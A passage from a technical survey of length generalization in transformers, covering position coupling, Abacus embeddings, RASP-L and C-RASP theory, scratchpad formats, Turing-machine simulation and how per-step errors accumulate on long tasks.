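Copying is a purer test of lookup because it requires no calculation. Cho and colleagues gave each symbol and its copy the same position ID and trained a one-layer model on strings of up to 40 digits. The model was nearly perfect on strings of up to 300 digits. Even with six layers, models that used NoPE or ordinary position IDs from a random start failed as soon as the strings were longer than those in training.

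McLeish and colleagues also tested alignment on a task that requires almost no arithmetic. The model saw two strings that were all zeros except for a single 1 in one of them, and had to write a string as long as the longer one, with the 1 in the same place. Abacus embeddings greatly improved accuracy, but it was still lower than for addition. Most wrong answers had one zero too many or too few. The embeddings made it easier to place the 1, but the model still had difficulty writing a long row of identical symbols.

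In multiplication, the benefit depends on whether one or both numbers can get longer. Cho and colleagues fixed the second number at two digits and trained on first numbers of up to 40 digits. With two or more layers, the models generalized to first numbers of about 90 digits. The group's later paper puts this at 100 or more. McLeish and colleagues let both numbers vary. Their looped models were almost perfect on numbers of up to 15 digits, the longest in training, but accuracy beyond that was close to zero.

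With a two-digit multiplier, each answer digit depends on a limited number of digits and a carry, however long the other number is. When both numbers grow, the middle digits of the answer depend on more products of digit pairs. Marking each digit's place value doesn't reduce the number of products the model has to combine in one step.

Sorting clearly separates the two kinds of growth, more numbers and more digits per number. McLeish and colleagues trained eight-layer models on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. Each number was labeled with a letter, and the model had to output the letters in order of their numbers' size. The table shows exact-match accuracy on larger problems.

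| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4% | 9.7% | 21.1% |
| Both longer | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

Abacus embeddings, which encode each digit's position within its number, helped when the numbers got longer. They did worse than FIRE when the list got longer, since they don't encode a number's position in the list.

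### Coupling a scratchpad to its input

In the tasks above, the model writes the answer directly. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho and colleagues apply position coupling to written procedures, beginning with the parity scratchpad. Each bit gets the same ID as the state that the model writes after processing it. For the running example, the IDs are:

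| | IDs |
|---|---|
| Input bits 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 | 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| End mark | 1 |
| States 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |

To write the third state, the model combines the second state, which has ID 3, with the bit that has ID 4. At every step, the ID of the required bit is one higher than that of the latest token, whereas in the standard format the distance between them grows with the length of the string.

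Without a scratchpad, models with NoPE, RoPE or FIRE fell to chance accuracy on strings slightly longer than those in training. With the scratchpad, models with NoPE or FIRE generalized to about 35 bits. Models that used both the scratchpad and coupled positions were nearly perfect up to 100 bits.

A sum of many numbers needs a second kind of ID. For 57 + 48 + 96, the model writes the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, all reversed and padded:

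057 + 048 + 096 = 000 > 750 > 501 > 102

The first ID gives a digit's place value, as before, but 7, 8 and 6 are all units digits, so place value alone doesn't determine which of them to add next. A second ID therefore gives the order of the numbers and links each operand to its running total. To begin the last total, the model uses both IDs to find the 6 in 096 and the 5 in the previous total, 501. They add up to 11, so it writes 1.

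The largest test problems had 30 numbers of 30 digits each, three times the training limit for both the number of operands and their length. An answer counted as correct only if the scratchpad was correct too, which for these problems meant 1,023 correct tokens in a row.

| Positions | Without a scratchpad | With a scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE or FIRE | Near zero beyond the training range | Failure by 13 numbers of 13 digits |
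| Position coupling | Near zero beyond the training range | At least 67.8% at every size tested |

These figures are for six-layer models. Models with two layers and two heads per layer did even better, with a median of at least 90.0% at every size. Neither the scratchpad nor the coupling alone came close to this.

The attention patterns help explain why. Cho and colleagues gave sums of eleven numbers to a model trained with FIRE and no scratchpad. For each answer digit, one head attended to eleven places, one in each number. A model with both aids attended to a small, fixed set of tokens, usually one in the question and one in the scratchpad. Cho and colleagues also prove that one layer with four heads is enough for this format, and that the dimension of the token vectors only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of operands and of their length.

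Models trained on 20,000 examples did about as well as models trained on 10 million examples of the same lengths. This suggests that the failures did not come from too little training data at those lengths.

For multiplication, the scratchpad has two stages. To multiply 37 by 925, the model first multiplies 37 by each digit of 925, which gives 185, 74 and 333. It then adds these results, shifting each to the correct place value, and gets running totals of 185, 925 and 34,225. Some digits change place value between the stages. For example, the 4 in 74 counts as 40 in the second stage. The researchers therefore use a third kind of ID.

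After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, the models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with a median exact match of at least 78.55%. With the same scratchpad, models using NoPE or FIRE had some success only up to about 12 digits. Without a scratchpad, none of the models learned multiplication even at the training lengths. McLeish and colleagues' models did, and Cho and colleagues suspect this is because the two groups implemented attention differently.

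### Few operands, close together

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory of why both aids are needed. It predicts length generalization if the next token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens (the sparsity, k) and the greatest distance between those tokens (the locality) does not grow with the input.

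A scratchpad can provide sparsity. The parity of a string depends on every bit, but when a model writes out the running parity, each written state depends on only two tokens, the previous state and the current bit. These tokens lie farther apart in longer strings, so the scratchpad does not provide locality. Position coupling does, because it gives the two tokens position IDs that differ by at most one.

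The main theorem concerns an idealised form of attention that examines sets of k tokens at once, and only sets that fit within a limited span. Suppose this class contains a rule with an average error of at most δ at every length. Golowich and colleagues prove that the rule with the lowest error on lengths from L/2 to L has an error of at most

η_L · η_M · L · M² · δ

on inputs of a longer length M. Here η measures how much the likely places of the relevant tokens differ between lengths. L must be at least four times the permitted span.

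If δ is zero, the error on longer inputs is also zero, but otherwise the guarantee is weak. In a simple case from the paper, where η equals the length, training on up to 20 tokens and testing at 100 gives a bound of 400 million times δ. The researchers did not try to tighten the bound. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best rule in the class, which real training may not do.

They show with small examples why the conditions matter. For example, a model might have to detect two marked tokens. One rule works only if the tokens are neighbors, and another also works if they are two places apart. If the tokens are always neighbors in training, both rules fit the data perfectly, so the data doesn't favor the better one. The first rule then fails on longer inputs in which the tokens are two places apart.

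### Testing the number of operands

In one experiment, Golowich and colleagues trained a model to find the parity of selected bits in a sequence. The input alternates numbers and bits, and each number shows whether the next bit counts. They trained on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 500. They used RoPE and skipped some position IDs during training, so that short sequences contained large distances.

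When trained on examples with up to eight relevant bits, the model was nearly perfect at 500 tokens if the test examples also had at most eight. With more than eight, accuracy fell quickly, even at lengths seen in training. When training included up to 10 or 12 relevant bits, length generalization was worse for examples with more relevant bits. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern agrees with the theory.

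In a second experiment, the researchers trained models with coupled positions to write every state of the parity scratchpad, or only every second, third or fourth state. A model that writes every third state has to combine three new bits with the old parity in one step. All versions were nearly perfect at the training lengths of up to 20 bits. On strings of up to 100 bits, the versions with fewer operands per step did better, even though they wrote more tokens. This suggests that output length was not the main problem.

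Golowich and colleagues also looked for sparsity in ordinary text. They trained a language model on passages of 64 tokens and extended its context to 128. For each prediction, they kept only the five most influential tokens from the distant half of the text. This preserved nearly all of the distant half's benefit. The extension is modest, but the result suggests that predictions in ordinary language can also depend on few distant tokens.

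### Letting the model predict the position IDs

For parity and addition, the length of the input determines all the IDs, so software can assign them in advance. It can't do this when the next operand depends on an earlier result. Suppose a list contains a ← f, c ← k and f ← m, and the model has to follow the chain that starts at a. After reading a ← f, it must go to the line that begins with f. Software that supplied the ID of that line would be doing part of the task for the model.

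Golowich and colleagues solve this with predictive position coupling. At each step, the model predicts the next token and its position ID, and both become input for the following step. An answer counts as correct only if every token and every ID is correct.

They tested the method on lists that mixed several chains. Given a starting variable, the model had to write out its chain of two to five links. It generalized well to lists up to three times as long as those in training. Removing the coupling made length generalization much worse, and so did removing the scratchpad as well. Results without coupling also varied considerably between training runs.

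For each chain length, the longer lists in this experiment contained more chains, so the model had more lines to search but no more steps to write. The result is evidence that a model can learn to find its own operands among more distractors, but not that it can continue the procedure for more steps than in training.

### Who supplies the alignment?

These experiments are strong evidence that lookup causes many of the failures. The coupled models did far better than models with ordinary position IDs that began at a random number, because they also had information about which digits belong together. Single-layer networks could evidently learn the rest of the task in a way that works for much longer numbers. Some of the gain may come from making it easier to know when to stop, since the coupled IDs also mark where a number ends.

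But the designers matched units with units in the input, so the models did not discover the alignment themselves. Cho and colleagues aim to put the known structure of a task into the transformer, and they name the need for a known structure as a limitation. In the later paper, they add that choosing the scratchpad and IDs still relies heavily on intuition. Success with coupled positions therefore can't show that an ordinary transformer would find the same procedure by itself.

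One reply is that a computer doesn't discover its addressing either. Engineers build the circuits that fetch a value from a given place in memory, and we still say that the computer executes its program. On this view, position coupling replaces a poor addressing system, ordinary position IDs, with a better one. A model that is given its addresses can still carry out every update itself. In the coupled parity task, for instance, the IDs show where the next bit is, but the model has to combine that bit with the old state.

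The comparison is only partly right. A computer's addressing circuits are the same for all programs, and the program determines which address to read next. In position coupling for addition, the position IDs already specify which digits each step needs. Parity, addition and multiplication each require a different scheme, so the designer supplies part of the program along with the hardware. Abacus embeddings are closer to general hardware because they number digits the same way for every task. They also leave more for the model to learn, which is consistent with their weaker results on long lists and long multiplications.

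Predictive position coupling comes closest to a computer, because the model predicts the next address. The designer still writes the correct position IDs in the training examples, but the designer also writes the correct scratchpad steps. If a model can learn to execute steps from worked examples, it is hard to see why learning addresses the same way should count against the method. A harder test would be to train one model on several procedures and see whether it can predict useful position IDs for a new procedure.

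## Which written procedures a transformer can learn to run at any length

Index hints and coupled positions fix procedures that researchers had already seen fail. A more general account would predict, before training, which procedures a transformer can learn from short examples and then run on long ones. One way to predict this is to try writing the procedure in a programming language that contains only operations a transformer can easily perform. If one short program works for every input length, a transformer may be able to learn the procedure.

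### The RASP-L conjecture

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language modeled on the transformer, in 2021. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. Some instructions apply one function to every position, as an MLP does. In others, which work like attention, each position selects the earlier positions that pass a test, such as having the same token, and averages their values. RASP has no loops, because a transformer runs each of its layers only once per token.

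Zhou and colleagues considered RASP too permissive because it includes programs that someone could write into a transformer's weights but training would be unlikely to find. Their version, RASP-L, allows only small whole numbers. A program may compare the order of two positions or step forward or back by one position, but may not do other arithmetic with positions.

They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

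1. Realizability: a single transformer, with one set of weights, can produce the correct next token at every input length.
2. Simplicity: a short RASP-L program can do the same.
3. Diversity: the training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The conjecture is based on a guess that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. On this view, a model learns a shortcut when the shortcut fits the training data and has a shorter program than the intended procedure.

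Zhou and colleagues exclude index arithmetic (calculations with positions) because what a model learns about it at one length may not carry over to another. For example, a model has to halve a position number to find the middle of an input, and position vectors that make this work for 20 tokens may not work for 50. The researchers describe this as a feature of standard training and don't claim that transformers can never overcome it. The usual parity scratchpad also needs index arithmetic, since the model has to calculate 10 − 8 + 1 = 3 to find the third bit of the running example.

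The conjecture agreed with their results on seven tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program found? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect up to 150 numbers after training on up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent token | Yes | Median of 50% at 60 tokens after training on only up to 10 |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | Yes | Perfect at 50 tokens after training on up to 40 |
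| Sort | Yes | Strong at 50 tokens after training on 35 or more |
| Copy a string of two symbols | No | Failure |
| Addition and parity without hints | No | No better than chance at five extra tokens |

An induction head is enough to copy a string whose tokens all differ, but in a string with only two symbols, each symbol occurs many times, so the model has to calculate a position.

Another experiment tested the guess about short programs on strings of a fixed length. The model had to decide whether all 20 bits of a string were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so a model could ignore them and still be right every time. Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on strings whose only zero was among those five bits, and it answered every one correctly. This is the expected result if the model learned a one-line RASP-L program that searches the whole string for a zero. A rival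 theory, in which networks learn the polynomial of lowest degree that fits the data, predicts that the model would ignore the last five bits.

The researchers also tested whether the counting models behaved like the counting program by replacing the correct sequence with random numbers and checking what the models would write next. Like the program, the models almost always added one to the latest number, whatever came before it. They were less reliable at stopping, and some would have ended the sequence too early.

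The conjecture is hard to apply because finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable. When researchers fail to find a short one, they can't be sure that none exists. Zhou and colleagues also can't predict how far beyond the training lengths a model will succeed.

### When writing out the steps makes things worse

If the conjecture is right, a scratchpad helps when each written step has a simpler program than the original task. Steps that look sensible to a person may not meet this condition.

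Zhou and colleagues showed that a scratchpad can hurt performance on the task of finding the most frequent token, which their models handled well without one. They added intermediate steps that seem natural to people but require a more complex RASP-L program than the task itself. Models trained with these steps learned more slowly and did much worse on sequences of 50 tokens. Their final answers were also less accurate, so the drop did not come only from mistakes in the added steps. Another version, which listed tokens in order of appearance so that the model did not have to sort them, had a similar effect.

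A similar contrast appeared on parity. One scratchpad gave the last digit of the number of ones and then the answer. It was much shorter than the scratchpad with index hints, but models learned it more slowly, and none generalized well to 50 bits. The model still has to count the ones in the whole string in one step to write that digit. The number of written tokens is therefore a poor guide to how hard a procedure is to learn.

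### Replacing lookup with counting

The RASP-L conjecture is informal, so later researchers turned to C-RASP, a related language that allows proofs. Yang and Chiang introduced it in 2024, and the C stands for counting. A C-RASP program can check which token is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and add, subtract and compare these counts. For example, to check that brackets are balanced and never more than four deep, a program subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. The difference must stay between 0 and 4 and end at 0. The program doesn't need to work out which opening bracket belongs to which closing one.

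In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), Huang, Yang and colleagues showed that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealized learner will generalize to longer inputs once its training examples are long enough. The learner receives all examples up to some length and selects a transformer that fits every one, with a preference for simple models. It considers only transformers in which the effect of one position on another depends on their distance and vanishes beyond a certain distance. The result applies to transformers with NoPE, and it extends to absolute positional encodings with a form of C-RASP that can also look back a fixed number of tokens.

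Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, apply this theory to scratchpads. Their C-RASP program for parity writes E for even and O for odd:

1. Write E.
2. Compare the number of states written so far with the number of ones in the input. If there are no more states than ones, write the opposite of the last state and repeat this step.
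3. Otherwise, write a separator, copy the last state as the answer, and stop.

The running example, 1 0 1 0 0 1 1, has four ones, so the program writes E O E O E and answers E. The program compares two totals instead of looking up individual operand bits, the step that caused most of the trouble in the standard procedure. This comparison also determines when to stop.

### The limit of a fixed vocabulary

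Kraus and colleagues describe the limits of such scratchpads using a class of problems called TC⁰. Boolean circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input's length, and a gate may test whether at least a given number of its inputs are 1. Roughly, a machine can solve these problems by counting many things in parallel, in a fixed number of rounds.

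Parity is in TC⁰, but most researchers believe that Boolean evaluation and S₅ are not. In Boolean evaluation, the model evaluates a nested formula such as "false or not (false and true)". In S₅, it tracks five objects through a series of swaps.

In principle, scratchpads let transformers solve problems outside TC⁰. But Kraus and colleagues prove that if the vocabulary is finite, any yes-or-no problem with a C-RASP scratchpad is in TC⁰, no matter how long the scratchpad is. In that setting, the idealized learner can't learn to solve problems outside TC⁰ at every length.

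The proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has the input, and Bob has to write the scratchpad without seeing it. A C-RASP program uses only a fixed set of counts, so Alice can send Bob those counts as they stand at the end of the input and at a few positions just before it. A count over a million tokens takes only about 20 bits, so the number of possible messages grows only polynomially with the input length. Bob's answer depends only on the message, however much he writes, so a TC⁰ circuit can compute the counts and look up his answer in a table with one row for each possible message.

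The proof also explains why tracking swaps is much harder than computing parity. A string's parity depends only on how many ones it contains, but the final arrangement of five objects depends on the order of the swaps, which a few totals can't record.

For a problem outside TC⁰, the proof shows that the idealized learner fails if test lengths outgrow training lengths fast enough, not that a model will fail at twice its training length. Kraus and colleagues expect the same limit with RoPE and ALiBi, because researchers have translated transformers with those encodings into C-RASP. Specially designed encodings can avoid the limit. Jiang and colleagues (2026) used some to get a length-generalizing simulation of any computation, though nobody has yet trained a language model with them.

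### Signposts and a log of changes

Kraus and colleagues avoid the limit by letting the vocabulary grow. They place a different signpost token after every input symbol, so 1 0 1 becomes 1 c₁ 0 c₂ 1 c₃. The program can test whether two signposts match or are neighbours in the list, but it can't treat any particular signpost specially, so a rule that works for c₅ also works for c₅₀₀. In training, the signposts start at a random place in the list, much like index hints. The theory helps explain why those hints work.

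With signposts, a scratchpad can simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any algorithm. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. At each step, the symbol in the cell and the machine's current state determine what the head writes, which way it moves, and the next state.

The scratchpad uses four tokens for each step: the state, the signpost of the current cell, a separator, and a record of what happened to the cell. The model needs the cell's current contents before it can apply a rule. The signpost leads to every earlier record of that cell, but only the latest one is correct. Transformers have the same difficulty finding the latest of several matches on the flip-flop task.

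Kraus and colleagues remove this difficulty by recording changes instead of values. A record reads "0 → 1", "1 → 0" or "keep". The program then computes a balance for each symbol:

balance = (1 if the cell started with this symbol, otherwise 0) + changes to it − changes away from it

The current symbol always has a balance of 1, and every other symbol has a balance of 0. Suppose a cell starts at 0, and the log contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0.

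| Symbol | At the start | Changes to it | Changes away from it | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The program can work out that the cell now holds 1 without knowing which change came last. A log of plain values would not be enough, because the sequences 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 both contain two ones and a zero, but the cell ends at 1 after the first sequence and at 0 after the second.

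Kraus and colleagues prove that, with this format, a program in an extended version of C-RASP can simulate any Turing machine. The scratchpad's length grows only in proportion to the machine's running time plus the input length. An idealized learner adapted to growing vocabularies can learn this simulation in a form that works on longer inputs.

Real transformers may have more trouble with very long logs. If a cell has changed 1,001 times, the program has to distinguish 501 changes in one direction from 500 in the other. Attention computes averages, so a difference of one becomes harder to detect as the totals grow.

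### Trained models did better, within limits

The proof doesn't show that ordinary training will find such a program. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on sampled examples. It doesn't examine every short input or search for the simplest model that fits.

Kraus and colleagues therefore trained small transformers with 25 million parameters from scratch, using absolute positions that started at random offsets. In their main experiments, they trained the models on problems of length up to 30 and tested them on problems of length up to 60.

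| Task | Plain scratchpad | Changed scratchpad | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | The parity after every bit | A new state only when the parity changes | From failure to robust generalization at twice the training length |
| Boolean evaluation | The truth value of each part of the formula | The same values with signposts | Marked improvement |
| S₅ | The full arrangement after every swap | Signposts for the swaps and variables | Generalization to 1.7 times the training length |
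| S₅ | The full arrangement after every swap | Signposts and a log of changes | Further improvement |

These results come from the best three of seven random seeds for each format. The researchers chose these seeds using a validation set that included problems longer than those in training. The scores therefore show what training can achieve with these formats, but not how often it does.

S₅ was especially difficult. The researchers gave some important tokens up to seven times the normal weight in training. When they trained on problems of up to 50 swaps, only one run with signposts and a change log generalized. They suspect these models needed more training.

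In Boolean evaluation, the signposts also include part of the procedure, supplied by the designer as in position coupling. Software numbers the parts of the formula in the order the model should evaluate them and lists the numbers of each operator's operands beside it. In "false or not (false and true)", for example, "not" comes with the number of the bracketed part. The model still has to retrieve the values and apply the operators, but it doesn't have to work out the structure of the formula.

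Kraus and colleagues used a simpler version of the swapping task, with only two kinds of object, to help show what each change contributed. They recorded the first mistake in each scratchpad. With signposts, models copied the wrong swap or variable much less often. On longer problems, most of the remaining mistakes were wrong updates, in which the model named the right swap but wrote the wrong new state. The change log kept these rare. Some apparent update errors may therefore be lookup errors, because the model can't write the new state without finding the latest contents of each variable.

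The researchers also tried these formats, without further training, on three open language models that are well behind current ones: Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Mistral Small (24 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Each prompt contained five solved examples and used ordinary numbers as signposts. On Boolean evaluation and S₅ problems of length 10 to 30, the signposts generally improved accuracy, especially on longer problems. Without them, some scores on long problems were worse than random guessing because the models stopped following the required format.

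In the change log test, the models read a short program that assigned numbers to variables, then had to give some of the final values without writing any steps. Comments such as "node_b: 1 -> 0" clearly improved their answers. But these comments also repeated each new value and marked which lines replaced an old value. Kraus and colleagues did not compare them with comments that gave only the new value, so we can't tell how much recording the change itself helped.

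The need for an endless vocabulary is less of a problem in practice, because a context window of N tokens can hold at most N/2 symbols with signposts, so the model needs only N/2 different signposts. According to Kraus and colleagues, how to make gradient descent reliably find the general program is still an open question.

### Copying the whole tape

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, also base their scratchpad on Turing machines, but the model rewrites the whole tape at every step. For 653 + 49, it writes:

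653+49 | 65d+4j(1,2) | 6f+e(1,02) | g+^(0,702) | 702

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits that the model is adding. In the second entry, d and j are 3 and 9, which add up to 12, so the brackets contain the carry 1 and the result 2. The next entry drops these digits and marks the 5 and the 4. The sign ^ means that a number has no digits left. The model has to copy the remaining digits correctly, but it doesn't have to count places to find the current ones, because they are always at the ends of the two numbers.

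For copying, the transformer uses a positional encoding called Hard-ALiBi. Some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens, while the others attend to the whole context and have no positional encoding. Together, the heads can find an earlier occurrence of the last n tokens by matching their content, then copy the token that came next.

Hou and colleagues trained 150-million-parameter models from scratch on each task:

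| Task | Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | Up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | Up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fitting a line by gradient descent | Up to 50 data points | 80 data points | 95%, allowing small rounding errors |

Accuracy on long sums varied between training runs, but less than in Zhou, Alon and colleagues' experiments with index hints and FIRE. The researchers also trained models on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The models were almost perfect on tapes two to three times longer than those in training, but they had to predict only one step at a time, so the test doesn't show whether mistakes would add up over many steps.

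Hou and colleagues prove that a RASP program can simulate a Turing machine in this way, but only if the input contains no repeated run of n tokens and the machine never produces one. If "7 4 1" occurs twice on the tape, a model that matches three tokens can't determine which copy to continue from. Random digits rarely cause this problem if n is large enough, but a long row of zeros always does. As Kraus and colleagues point out, this restriction means the method can't simulate every Turing machine. The restriction also fits McLeish and colleagues' finding that models often wrote one zero too many or too few.

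Copying the tape for a 100-digit sum takes roughly 16,000 tokens, while the change log takes only four tokens per step of the machine. But the change log works only if the model has access to the whole history. A model that copies the tape needs only the latest copy, and Hou and colleagues' models added 100-digit numbers with access to no more than the last 500 tokens.

### Using only the previous state

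*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* proposes a similar restriction, called an inductive scratchpad, in which the model computes each new state from only the question and the previous state, so older states can't interfere. The parity format with a pointer to the current bit is one example.

The proposal grew out of a theory about which tasks transformers can learn. The paper defines a task's globality as the smallest number of input tokens that together give a usable clue to the answer, when the model also knows how often each token occurs. Under the paper's conjecture, transformers can learn a task efficiently only if this number stays constant as inputs grow.

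The main example is a network of 2n points forming either one large ring or two separate rings. The model must decide whether two given points are connected. Any set of fewer than n links looks the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

A scratchpad can help if each step depends on only a few tokens, but the designer has to teach the model those steps. Under certain assumptions, giving the model space to write without showing it what to write provably does not help on a variant of the ring task. Some scratchpads let models learn a task but not generalize to longer inputs. With inductive scratchpads, models generalized from 10-digit to 18-digit addition, or from 4 to 26 digits with a different format. On parity, they generalized from 30 bits to between 50 and 55.

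An inductive scratchpad keeps earlier states from interfering, but the model still has to find what it needs in the question and the latest state. Mannem and colleagues' results on larger puzzles suggest that this can be hard too.

### How long the training examples have to be

The C-RASP guarantee applies once training examples are long enough, but it doesn't specify that length. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) ask whether it can be calculated.

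Suppose we know only that the correct program has size c or less. Two programs of that size may agree on all short strings and differ only on longer ones. To tell them apart, the learner needs a string on which they differ, so the necessary training length is

f(c) = the largest value, over all pairs of programs that ever differ, of the length of the shortest string on which they differ.

A learner can identify the right behaviour once it has seen the correct answer for every string up to a certain length. In 2025, Chen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on this length for some simple kinds of C-RASP program. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate such a bound for C-RASP in general, even for programs that only count positions and then count the positions where those counts meet some condition. The necessary length therefore grows faster than any computable function.

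The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have proved that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts only strings encoding a solution. For instance, the string encoding 2 × 3 = 6 has two x's followed by three copies of "zzyZZY", so it contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The program can check that every block of z's is as long as the block of x's by comparing counts along the way.

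This program differs from one that rejects every string only if the equation has a solution. If we could calculate how long the shortest string they treat differently might be, we could check all strings up to that length and determine whether any given equation has a solution. No method can do that for every equation, so we can't calculate the length either.

Yang and colleagues suggest this as one reason length generalization eventually breaks down in experiments. But the result concerns the worst possible pair of programs and a learner that must be right at every length, so it does not imply that addition or parity requires extremely long training examples. The failures on those tasks have a more immediate explanation, because better labels or position IDs can greatly extend the range of lengths a model handles without longer training examples.

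The result is more favorable if the transformer also rounds the numbers inside its attention layers to a fixed precision, which means it can count only up to some threshold. For this restricted class, Yang and colleagues prove that the necessary training length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and that some programs need strings that long. For example, a program that accepts only a string of exactly 1,000,000 a's is very short, because the number can be written in only 20 binary digits. The learner has to see that string to distinguish the program from one that rejects everything.

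Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, point out that such strings have short descriptions. For example, "the letter a, 1,000,000 times" is much shorter than the string itself. They prove that if two programs in the restricted class ever differ, they differ on a string whose compressed description is only polynomially long. The same holds for C-RASP programs that don't nest one count inside another. The strings themselves can still be exponentially long, but the upper limit on the number of training strings the learner needs falls from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program.

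This result helps explain why, in experiments, transformers computing parity don't generalize to longer strings even when the strings contain at most, say, 50 ones. The original theory predicts that they will, because C-RASP has a program for the parity of such strings, although it has none for arbitrary strings without a scratchpad.

Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the program, which has to list every even total separately, from zero, two and four ones up to 50. This resembles the shortcut that Anil and colleagues found, in which models learned the answer for each total. The program grows in proportion to the limit on the number of ones, so the number of training strings needed may grow exponentially with that limit. A program that checks whether a string has more than 50 ones only has to store the number 50. Its size grows with the number's binary digits, and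 the number of training strings needed grows polynomially with the number itself. In their experiments, models generalized almost perfectly on this task but failed on the limited version of parity. The exponential figure is an upper bound, so these failures are consistent with the explanation but don't prove that parity needs so many examples.

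## Accumulated small errors compared with a broken procedure

A model that has learned a procedure correctly can still fail on long inputs, because every extra step is another chance to make an error. In the parity and addition failures, the models instead began to use the wrong tokens once inputs exceeded the training lengths. Final-answer accuracy falls with length in both cases, so the decline is weak evidence for either explanation.

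### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. The chance of n right steps in a row is then pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 0.5 and p close to 1, this is about 0.693 / (1 − p).

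| Per-step accuracy | Steps until half of all runs have failed | Flawless runs of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | Practically none |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 90% |

If errors at each step are independent, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets a model typically run about ten times as many steps before its first mistake. Per-step accuracies of 99.9% and 99.99% are hard to distinguish on a test of single steps, but they give about a 37% and a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-step task without a mistake.

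### Telling slips from a break

Three hypothetical models show how the two kinds of failure differ. Model A gets 1% of its steps wrong in problems of every length. Model B gets 0.1% wrong up to step 50 and 5% wrong after that. Model C gets 0.1% wrong in problems of up to 50 steps, but in longer problems it gets 5% wrong from the first step. The table shows how often each would finish without an error.

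| Steps in the problem | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.04% | 0.004% |

On a logarithmic scale, model A's results form a straight line, while those of B and C bend sharply after 50 steps. The bend is easy to miss with noisy data from a few lengths. As Serval points out in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a constant error rate and a rising one can both produce a steadily declining success curve. Serval therefore measures the hazard, the chance of an error at a given step in runs with no earlier error. The hazard is flat for model A and jumps at step 51 for model B.

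Model C's hazard is constant within any one problem, so we can detect the broken procedure only by comparing the same early steps in short and long problems. The fine-tuned parity models of Anil and colleagues made more errors on those steps in longer problems, whereas their best coin-flip model had a roughly constant error rate, like model A.

The location of errors can also help distinguish chance slips from a faulty procedure. Over many runs of the same procedure, chance slips should be scattered, while a fault in the procedure should recur at the same place.

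We rarely know the training lengths of large pretrained models, so we can look for a jump in the error rate but can't predict the length at which it should occur.

### Supplying the plan and the facts

One way to study execution in these models is to put the procedure in the prompt. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Nova et al., 2022) proposed this method, called algorithmic prompting. The prompt contains a few worked examples that explain how to carry out each step, and the model then applies the same steps to a new input.

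In the running-total task from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a dictionary in the prompt gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to the total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The model doesn't have to plan or recall any facts, because it is told which words to use and what their numbers are. It only has to look up each number and add it.

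The researchers tested two families of open models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion), and had them answer without writing any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn started near 100% and fell as the conversation went on, although a constant accuracy of 95.5% would have given the same result at 15 turns.

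Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on the first turn. The task needs no outside knowledge, so the extra parameters must have helped with execution.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

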